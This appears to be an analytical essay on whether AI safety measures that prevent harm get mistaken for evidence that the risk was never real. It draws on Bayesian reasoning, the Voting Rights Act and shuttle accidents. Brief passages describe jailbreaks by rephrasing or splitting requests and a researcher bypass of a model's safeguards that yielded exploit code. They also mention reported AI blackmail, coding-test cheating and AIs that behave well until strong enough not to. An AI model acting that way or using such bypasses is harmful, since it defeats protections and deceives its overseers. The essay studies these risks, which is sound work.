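# Would successful AI risk mitigation be taken as proof that the risk was never real?

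## The argument and the terms it uses

In May 2025 Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had tested the model before release but, according to its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), published nine months later, describes real cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, but no biological attack.

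A quiet period is a stretch of time in which a predicted harm does not occur. The protections may have worked, there may have been little to protect against, or nobody may have tried to cause the harm. Some people who worry about AI expect the public to conclude that the danger was never real, whatever the truth, and to stop supporting the measures that may have prevented the harm. The error they have in mind is usually called the preparedness paradox, in which effective prevention leaves little damage, so people conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

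### Evaluations, safeguards and frameworks

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or if the model did it unprompted. For biological weapons, testers may compare a model's answers to long technical questions with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps novices. METR, a research group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, mentions both methods in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability, or no significant added danger, gives a null result.

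A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, and a safeguard is a mitigation that developers build into or around an AI system. The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, with more than 100 security controls, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its protections. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. None of these measures is completely reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing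 a request or breaking it into smaller steps, which is why developers layer several safeguards.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities would trigger which protections. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and the company must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a planned release. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

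A framework can also require protections when the danger is merely uncertain, as happened with Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required the higher standard for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. A developer that follows a rule like this will sometimes apply protections to a model that was harmless in the relevant respect, and outsiders can't distinguish that case from one in which the protections prevented harm.

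### From prevention to weaker protection in four steps

The argument runs as a chain:

1. Mitigation works, so nobody sees the harm.
2. People infer that the risk was small.
3. Support for safety measures falls.
4. Developers or governments weaken the protections.

Any of the four steps can fail. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). The 70% figure is illustrative. People can easily find each step plausible and forget that the conclusion needs all of them.

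Mitigation can explain an absence of harm only if a model was able to help, someone was willing to misuse it, and no other obstacle would have stopped that person. An attacker who cannot obtain or grow a pathogen, for example, fails with or without a classifier. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far such material barriers still constrain people who want biological or chemical weapons. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the mitigation, and the averted harm is the harm in the counterfactual minus the harm that occurred. If no harm occurred, the averted harm equals the counterfactual harm, which nobody observed and which could be anything from nothing to a catastrophe.

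The mitigation must also work almost completely, because partial success leaves victims who keep the risk in public view. Fraud and cyberattacks that use AI already have victims, so the chain is a poor description of AI risk as a whole. It fits particular harms that people have predicted but not yet seen, such as a mass-casualty biological attack.

People will infer that the risk was small only if they remember the warning, notice that it has not come true, and either don't know about the mitigation or give it little weight. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found six speakers arguing that the absence of past catastrophe breeds complacency. This is evidence of what worried people believe about others, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is complacent. The political scientist John Mueller does doubt the risk because earlier catastrophes failed to arrive. In *Artificial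 Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he compares the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with older alarms, including Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war. Mueller is not obviously making a mistake. Some of those forecasts may have been wrong from the start, while others may have failed because governments took the danger seriously, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

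Support for a safeguard can continue after people stop believing in the risk. A company may keep a safeguard because the law requires it, customers ask about it, or its engineers now treat it as ordinary practice. A lower estimate of the danger reduces support only where that support depended on fear of the danger and no other news is raising it.

Weakening the protections requires both the power to do it and a reason, and AI developers often have both. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, and a company that wrote its own voluntary framework can rewrite it. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for their own revision. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in that comparison, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, has since listed version 3.1. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its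 safety commitments*, objects to one change. In 2023 the company promised to define its next level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 with no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The episode shows how easily a company can change a voluntary commitment, but it doesn't show that a record without incidents led to the change.

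Loosening protections can also be the right decision. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the new measures for Opus 4 if further testing put the model below the threshold. The argument is about developers that drop a safeguard because nothing went wrong while it was in place, which may show only that the safeguard works. Decisions based on good tests are not open to this criticism, because the tests provide evidence about the model itself.

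### Three situations that look alike from outside

In AI, the term "successful mitigation" covers a null result, a safeguard that blocks misuse, and an incident that someone contains in time. All three end without serious harm, but they differ in how much there was to prevent.

Before Opus 4, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and concluded that it did not need the higher standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report on the Opus 4 measures, repeats that finding. If nobody ever builds a weapon with Sonnet 3.7, the higher standard deserves no credit, since the company released the model without it. People who conclude that the model posed little danger of this kind are agreeing with the test result. They are wrong only if the test missed something or if they apply the finding to later models. Opus 4 is hard to classify as either a null result or a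 working safeguard, because the tests had not settled whether it needed the higher standard when the company released it.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a clearer case of safeguards restricting a capability that the developer itself considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and the company admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests. A blocked request might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, so the number of blocked requests is not the number of attacks averted. The public sees hardly any of this, but it could see the timetable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in under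 three months Anthropic had gone from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class to offering one to everybody. People who don't know about the new classifiers may well see a false alarm rather than a problem that engineers solved.

Fable 5 is also an example of containment. Three days after its release, the US government placed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then suspended access for all users, trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

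An incident like this leaves dates, documents and a repair as evidence that something happened, but observers can still disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and concludes that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is correct, the containment averted very little, and a sceptic who dismisses the incident is closer to the truth than an advocate who calls it a narrow escape.

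### The preparedness paradox and its neighbours

The phrase "preparedness paradox" had other meanings before its current one. In 1949, General Omar Bradley told a subcommittee of the US Congress that military planners faced a preparedness paradox, because the country had to have military readiness but could go bankrupt paying for it. Later writers on crisis communication and business used the phrase in other senses. The current meaning became more common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people began to cite low case numbers as proof that the restrictions had been unnecessary.

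In that sense, a case is a preparedness paradox only if the danger was real and preparation reduced the damage. Anyone who applies the term to a case is therefore already assuming that prevention worked there, so the label is not evidence that it did.

Many people call the same thing the "prevention paradox", a term that means something else in epidemiology. In 1981, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox as the fact that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. If 1,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of falling ill and 100,000 others each have a 1 percent chance, the small group will produce about 100 cases and the large group about 1,000. Preventing most of the disease therefore means treating many people who would have stayed well anyway. Rose's point is about where cases come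 from, and it holds whether or not anyone later doubts the danger. The two ideas became confused in 2020, when the German virologist Christian Drosten and others used the term for public doubts about lockdowns.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to act in ways that make it false. In the Bible, Jonah announces that God will destroy Nineveh, the people mend their ways, and God spares the city. The term describes a warning's effect on events, whereas the preparedness paradox concerns what people believe afterwards. If the Ninevites still believed that the danger had been real, the prophecy defeated itself but no paradox arose. The paradox can also arise without a prediction, as when a city keeps up its flood walls out of habit for a century and then decides that the river was never dangerous.

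### The argument among people worried about AI

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, make this argument, usually starting from the millennium bug, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. One post, *Y2K*, treats the repair effort as successful practice for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. It gives two possible explanations for why so little went wrong, that the spending prevented the failures or that there was never much to prevent, and favours the first. It also notes that engineers in the 1990s had the advantage of being able to set a system's clock forward and watch what happened. The closest equivalent for AI developers is a capability evaluation, which is less informative because it can show what a model is able to do but not whether anyone would have used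 it to do harm.

Another post, *The world keeps getting saved and you don't notice*, applies the reasoning directly to AI. Its author complains that some people already think the alignment problem is exaggerated because chatbots seem to care about their users and refuse to give out bomb recipes, "as if that were not a man-made miracle". The author warns that if enough people assume a danger was imaginary, they might stop funding and supporting the work that prevents it. The post gives no example of funding lost this way.

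One reader replied that if a few computer systems had suffered disasters in 2000, one could estimate from them what the repairs had achieved elsewhere. If none did, one had to consider that the problem was overblown and the effort wasteful. The author partly conceded the point, explaining that the post was aimed at people who say the problem was completely made up and took no position on whether the response was proportionate to the risk. A sceptic could therefore accept the post's argument that the danger was real and still think it was much smaller than the warnings suggested.

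## When the absence of harm is evidence that a risk was small

A sceptic who points to a quiet record is relying on a sound principle. If a danger would probably have caused harm by now, the lack of harm is evidence that the danger is small or doesn't exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the quiet period would have been if the danger were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. In its odds form the rule is:

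posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

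### Five quiet years

In an illustrative example, an observer is 50% confident that a risk is real, or odds of 1 to 1. If the risk is real and nobody does anything about it, harm has a 40% chance of occurring each year. If the risk is not real, harm never occurs. Five years pass without harm.

An observer who ignores the mitigation would assume that a real risk had a 60% chance of causing no harm in any one year, and so a chance of about 0.078 (0.6⁵) of causing none in all five years. Since an illusory risk was certain to cause none, the likelihood ratio is 0.078, and the observer's confidence that the risk is real falls from 50% to about 7% (0.078 ÷ 1.078).

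Now suppose the observer knows that a mitigation was in place throughout and cut the yearly chance of harm to 2%. Even if the risk was real, the probability of five years without harm was then 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the observer's confidence that the risk was real falls only to about 47%.

Few people know that much about how well a mitigation works. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the mitigation worked this well or did nothing should average the chances of seeing no harm from a real risk in the two cases, which gives 0.491, and end up about 33% confident that the risk is real. If it is real, that outcome is more than eleven times as likely with the working mitigation as with the useless one, so the chance that the mitigation worked rises from 50% to about 92%.

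| What the observer believes about the mitigation | Confidence that the risk is real after 5 quiet years | After 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| It did nothing | 7% | 0.6% |
| It cut the yearly chance of harm to 2% | 47% | 45% |
| Both are equally likely | 33% | 29% |

These observers began with the same opinion of the risk and saw the same events, so any disagreement about what the quiet years mean comes from their different opinions of how well the mitigation works. More quiet years won't settle that disagreement, because a well-controlled real risk and an illusory risk lead to almost the same record. The undecided observer's opinion of the risk therefore hardly changes between year five and year ten.

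All of them also end below 50%. Even someone who is sure that the mitigation works has reason to become somewhat less concerned, unless it works perfectly. This weakens the case for the mitigation but does not yet justify dropping it. After five quiet years, the undecided observer should put the chance of harm in the sixth year at under 2% with the mitigation and about 13% without it, compared with 20% for an unprotected year at the outset.

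The example favours the sceptic in one respect, because a 40% yearly chance of harm is very high. A danger with a 1% yearly chance would cause no harm for five years about 95% of the time even without mitigation, so five harmless years would be almost no evidence about whether the danger was real or the mitigation worked.

### "Our measures worked" as an excuse

In an old joke, a man on a train throws powder out of the window to keep elephants away. When another passenger points out that there are no elephants within a thousand miles, the man says this shows the powder works.

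When predicted harm doesn't arrive, anyone who warned of it can say that the measures worked, but they can't consistently count both harm and its absence as evidence of the danger. If harm would have raised their confidence in the danger, its absence has to lower it, if only slightly, because the confidence they expect to have after seeing the outcome must equal the confidence they started with.

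Mueller thinks that people worried about AI have found an even easier way to avoid being proved wrong. Morgenthau forecast a nuclear war in 1979 and added that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent it. In Mueller's view, that addition hurt Morgenthau's credibility as the years passed without one. People who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade have been more careful. If everyone is still here in ten years, Mueller writes, they can say that they were "90 percent right".

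He is correct that such a forecast is hard to discredit. A decade of survival has a 90% probability if the forecast is sound and 100% if there is no danger, so someone who began undecided between the two would still be 47% confident in the forecast. But this is true of every honest forecast of an unlikely event. An insurer's estimate of fire risk isn't refuted when one house doesn't burn down. A fairer test is a long series of forecasts. If thirty independent warnings had each given a 10% chance of disaster, the probability of no disaster would be only about 4%, and if none occurred, it would be reasonable to distrust the people who gave the warnings. Mueller's list of old alarms is a partial test of this kind, but several of them concern the same feared world war and so aren't independent, and the writers he quotes mostly described disaster as nearly certain.

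Mueller also allows mitigation a larger role than his mockery suggests. He takes the peaceful end of the Cold War as a sign that a *New York Times* editorial was essentially right that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is a reason for calm, but he is crediting restraint, so his point doesn't support the claim that the danger was imaginary.

The founders of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), make a sharper form of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that AIs trained by anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can test a theory of how training works if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent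 systems. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence, since its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a point that rewarding friendly talk in training would produce it whatever the system's goals were, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. But they also cite bad behaviour as support for their theory, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If those episodes support the theory, the many occasions on which a model could have misbehaved and didn't must be at least weak evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how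 often the theory predicts misbehaviour at this stage. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never made clear predictions of that kind in advance.

### What would separate the two explanations

Places or periods without the measure provide the most direct evidence. In the worked example, a real risk has only an 8% chance of causing no harm in an unprotected place for five years. If a comparable unprotected place also saw no harm, even an observer convinced that the mitigation was highly effective would have to lower their probability that the risk was real to about 7%. Harm there would show that the risk was real. The places need to be comparable because people tend to put protections where they expect harm, so an unprotected place may have seen none because it was always safe. When no good comparison exists, researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened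 without the measure, but all of them depend more on assumptions.

Blocked attacks show that someone tried to cause harm. The man on the train had no such evidence, since he could not point to any elephant that had turned back. But not every blocked request is an attempted attack, as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 showed.

Predictions made beforehand stop people from choosing an explanation to suit the result, but only if the two sides predict different things. "If we adopt this measure, there will be no attack" doesn't help, because the sceptic expects no attack either. A forecast of how many serious attempts the measure will catch, or of what will happen somewhere that doesn't adopt it, is more useful because the sceptic may predict something different, and either side could turn out wrong.

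### An improved record in court

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court drew opposite conclusions from the same improvement in Black voter registration and turnout. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had required certain states and counties to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. A formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of potential voters had registered or voted in 1964. Shortly before the Act, only 6.4 percent of African-Americans of voting age in Mississippi and 19.4 percent in Alabama were registered to vote. Preclearance was originally set to last five years, but Congress renewed it four times, most recently in 2006 for another 25 years. By then, Black and white registration and turnout in the covered places were nearly equal.

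Five of the nine judges concluded that things had "changed dramatically" and that current burdens had to be justified by current needs. They struck down the formula, so preclearance would apply nowhere unless Congress wrote a new one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that in the majority's view the "very success" of preclearance "demands its dormancy". She likened the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

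Ginsburg's umbrella comparison assumes that officials would still discriminate if allowed to, which was the point in dispute. Her evidence included blocked attempts. According to *Ginsburg, Dissenting*, Reed College's summary of her opinion, the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in covered places over 22 years. But objections had become much rarer by the end. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports only 76 between 2000 and 2012, five of them directly about registration. Officials may have lost interest in discriminating, or they may have learned not to propose what Washington would refuse.

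The majority had some reasons that did not depend on the danger being over. Preclearance made some states wait months or years for permission that their neighbours did not need, and the formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The majority also cited an appeals judge who found that Black registration and turnout were, if anything, higher in covered places than elsewhere. This suggests the formula no longer identified the places with the worst results, but it can't show that those places would do well without preclearance, because effective preclearance would produce the same pattern.

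When the Court ended preclearance, it became possible to compare voting with and without the measure. Within 24 hours, the Texas attorney general announced that a voter identification law suspended under federal review would take effect immediately. North Carolina soon passed broad restrictions, which a federal court struck down in 2016 for targeting Black voters "with almost surgical precision". Komisarchik and White compared how voting changed after 2013 in formerly covered counties and in the rest of the country. They found that the gaps between Black and white voters in registration and turnout had barely changed. Other researchers disagree, and Votebeat's *Shelby County decision widened racial gap in voter turnout, new study finds* (2024) covers one such result.

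The threat was still real, in that officials promptly did what preclearance had been stopping them from doing, yet the harm to turnout was small enough for researchers to dispute whether it occurred. Some protection also remained after 2013. Section 2 of the Act still banned discriminatory voting rules across the country, and the court used it against the North Carolina law, though only after a three-year legal battle. The law professor Pamela Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, argues that a later ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais*, has killed the Act itself. If she is right, the modest effects measured after 2013 may be a poor guide to what happens next.

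### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Some records show no catastrophe because a catastrophe would have left nobody alive to examine them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives. Survivors will find eruptions in about one period in eleven, although the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

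The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose survivors find one eruption in eleven periods. That count is about 72 times as likely if the chance per period is one in eleven as if it is one in two. Life's survival doesn't change the comparison, because the chance of surviving an eruption was 10% in both cases. The survivors should therefore treat the observed frequency as a roughly accurate estimate of the chance of an eruption, as they would with coin tosses.

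Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. Unlike an Earthling, the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but both have the same geological record. Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different estimates of the risk. His argument relies on a contested assumption about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and he expects disagreement about it. Still, the burden of proof seems to be on those who think the Earthling should ignore evidence that the Martian may use.

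*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) applies observer selection to policy. One civilisation tracks and deflects asteroids, while another ignores them. Both judge their strategies successful for as long as they exist, since an impact would destroy the careless civilisation before it could learn that it was wrong. If Thomas is right, the careless civilisation's survival is some evidence of safety, but it may be very weak. If impacts come once in millions of years, a civilisation should expect to go a few centuries without one. The careful civilisation is better informed because it has counted the asteroids it deflected.

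Observer selection is irrelevant to most predicted AI harms. An attack with an engineered pathogen that killed a million people would leave billions alive to notice it. Observer selection could matter only for extinction, and powerful AI has existed so briefly that survival so far would be weak evidence of a small risk even on Thomas's view.

### When the next system is stronger

In the worked example, every year was an equally good test of the same danger. But AI models change each year, and if a danger begins only above some level of ability, a record without harm from models below that level is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the record is no evidence about stronger models. For instance, the null result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not settle what protections Opus 4 needed.

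Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on such a break. They hold that an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction before the break, and that any attempt would succeed after it. Engineers must therefore develop their methods on weak systems, and the methods must work the first time they are used on a strong one. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the break is sharp. They expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. Developers would see problems during that period and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when language models became far more controllable.

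The disagreement is about how closely weaker systems resemble stronger ones, and it has to be settled separately for each kind of harm. Barnett and colleagues themselves regard risks with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery of users, as the most plausible. Failures of that kind should appear early and in mild forms, so an absence of harm so far is evidence that these risks are small. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to need to. Anyone who dismisses the good behaviour of current models as irrelevant to later ones, but treats their bad behaviour as a warning, also has to explain why only the bad behaviour carries over.

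Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the worry about stronger systems to an extreme. In their "Climb to Armageddon" argument, a quiet period could itself make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only take her higher, so a kind onlooker should refuse it and let her break a few bones now. The argument for AI has four premises:

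1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. One should not do what is expected to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not cover all safety work, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later. It applies best to measures that let developers move on to stronger systems. The classifiers that let Anthropic offer Claude Fable 5 to the general public are a plausible example.

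The most obvious reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires fine control and damage doesn't, and that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make failure certain, and that difference matters to the argument. Suppose that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one a million. Replacing a certain early failure with a certain late one would kill 990,000 more people. But if safety work prevents the early failure and leaves less than a 1% chance of the late one, it saves lives on average.

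Others accept that the first failure will be worse but argue that people might learn enough from it to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that their argument applies to each climb in turn, but this assumes that the climber learns little between climbs, which their opponents deny. Another reply is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a gamble on effects that nobody can predict. They take most seriously the reply that preventing small accidents is still right if the catastrophe will happen regardless. If a terrorist is going to destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does, it is still right to save the village he means to attack first, although his first attack will then be larger. They concede that such cases are complicated, but add that preventing small accidents could bring the catastrophe forward, because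 an AI industry that looks safe attracts more money and advances faster.

A net can also limit the damage when a climber falls, and AI could have an equivalent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that damage control can keep up with systems that keep getting more powerful, and note that some destruction is irreversible. But they allow that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down.

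In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the argument overlooks the measure Yudkowsky and others want, which is to stop building more powerful systems. A pause that holds does not increase the power of AI at the first failure, so the third premise does not apply to it. Someone could therefore reject the safety measures the argument criticizes and still support a pause.

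## Why reliable safety work goes unseen inside organisations

Research on accidents suggests that people who run a hazardous system, like the public, can misjudge why nothing has gone wrong, even though they know far more about the system's protections. It also suggests that protections sometimes weaken even when nobody has stopped believing in the danger.

### The dynamic non-event

The organisational theorist Karl Weick described reliability as a "dynamic non-event" in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987). Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues point out in *HRO and RE* (2019) that "dynamic" refers to the work, because people constantly adjust what they do, and "non-event" refers to the outcome, because no accident happens.

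Weick took some of his examples from air traffic control. In an ordinary case, two airliners might be converging at the same height. A controller notices several minutes ahead and tells one pilot to descend. That puts the plane in the path of a third, so the controller asks the third pilot to slow down. All three land safely and the passengers notice nothing. Someone who saw only the landings could not tell this hour from one in which no planes had converged.

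The controller knows what happened. Haavik and colleagues note that managers often don't see everyday work that is visible to the people who do it. Those managers may be the ones deciding how many controllers to employ.

### How protection loses ground

The psychologist James Reason described a trade-off between production and protection in which production has the advantage. Managers can see output, costs and delays every month, but the main sign of successful protection is that nothing bad has happened. An accident makes the need for protection obvious for a while. Between accidents, the accounts still list safety as a cost, and nobody measures the harm it prevents.

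In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how this pressure can move an organisation towards an accident without anyone choosing to take more risk. He described work as having three boundaries. The company fails financially if it crosses the first, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort, and they may not discover where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

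Backup defences make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant faces 100 dangerous situations a year and has three independent defences, each of which fails once in 100 times. All three will fail together about once in 10,000 years. If staff stop maintaining one of them, the remaining two will fail together about once in 100 years. The risk has risen a hundredfold, but the plant still has about a 90% chance of getting through the next decade without an accident. If a second defence lapses, the plant can expect about one accident a year.

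Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for passengers, cargo, scheduling and the crew's work had each tried to save time or money, and none could see how far the others had reduced the ship's safety. He argued that without the final mistake, another would very likely have caused an accident later. He also doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem for good, since they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

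The drift Rasmussen describes can weaken protections while everyone still believes in the risk, whereas the argument that successful mitigation undermines itself depends on people losing that belief first. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of his account, reproduces the drift, which suggests that his explanation is coherent. Because the simulation starts from his assumptions, it can't show how common such drift is in real organisations.

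Beliefs did change in the case the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied, the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for how engineers and managers had come to accept damage that the design did not allow. According to *Safety Culture*, a glossary of terms from accident research, NASA first accepted heat on the main seal, then erosion of that seal, then gas leaking past it, then gas reaching the backup seal, and finally erosion of the backup. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong even when the shuttle landed safely.

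### The foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam insulation from the external fuel tank hit its wing during launch. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed such debris, because the shuttle's heat-protection tiles were so fragile that light pressure from a thumbnail could mark them. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles. They said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known how much debris would hit it.

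Investigators found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had pictures, and inferred from tile damage that it had probably happened on the rest. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the point where the shuttle was attached to the tank. Six flights before Columbia's last are known to have lost foam there. NASA's responses to those losses and to other debris changed over the years.

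| Date | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of ramp foam | Repaired the tiles and closed the case without dealing with the cause |
| December 1988 | Debris, probably from a booster rocket, knocked off a tile | Adopted an improved booster coating and closed the case |
| January 1990 | Second known loss of ramp foam | Made small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas |
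| June 1992 | Third known loss, with the largest area of tile damage up to then | One office called it an accepted risk and another said it was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 and March 1994 | Fourth and fifth losses | Did not notice them until after the Columbia accident |
| 1993 | Foam loss from other parts of the tank on two flights | Classed it as within past experience |
| October 2002 | Sixth loss, with damage to a booster | Ordered a study, but flew two more missions before it was due |

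The 1988 flight came close to disaster. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said that without the plate the heat might have burned through. NASA changed the coating that had probably caused the damage, but fourteen years later its managers didn't treat the incident as a warning about debris in general. Psychologists have used laboratory experiments to study how people react to such near misses.

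NASA also relaxed its procedures. When it classed a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", staff were supposed to solve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In 1992 the agency launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open. In October 2002 managers declined to class the latest ramp loss as an anomaly, the first time they had done so for a ramp loss they knew about. They then let the deadline for the study slip until after Columbia's planned return.

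At the review before the next launch, managers saw a slide stating that lost foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The safety office estimated a 99 percent chance of no further ramp loss, although investigators later found losses on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures.

The safe flights were some evidence that foam was not very dangerous, but much less than the number 112 suggests, because few of those flights tested what would happen if a large piece hit a vulnerable part of the wing. If each of the six earlier ramp losses had carried a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still have returned safely about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

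Managers were also under pressure to stay on schedule. NASA wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Meeting that date required preparing and launching ten flights in less than 16 months. The shuttle programme had already cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

On 16 January 2003, foam from the external tank struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained any. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The investigators concluded that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

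The accident shows that experts with detailed records can treat survival as proof of a safety margin that nobody has measured. Managers who can do that despite visible damage may find it even easier when a safeguard leaves no damage to examine. The accident isn't a clear example of the preparedness paradox, though, because no effective measure against large foam strikes explains the earlier safe returns, which seem to have owed a good deal to luck. The problem was also visible, since debris damaged the shuttle on every flight.

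### Organisations that look for failure

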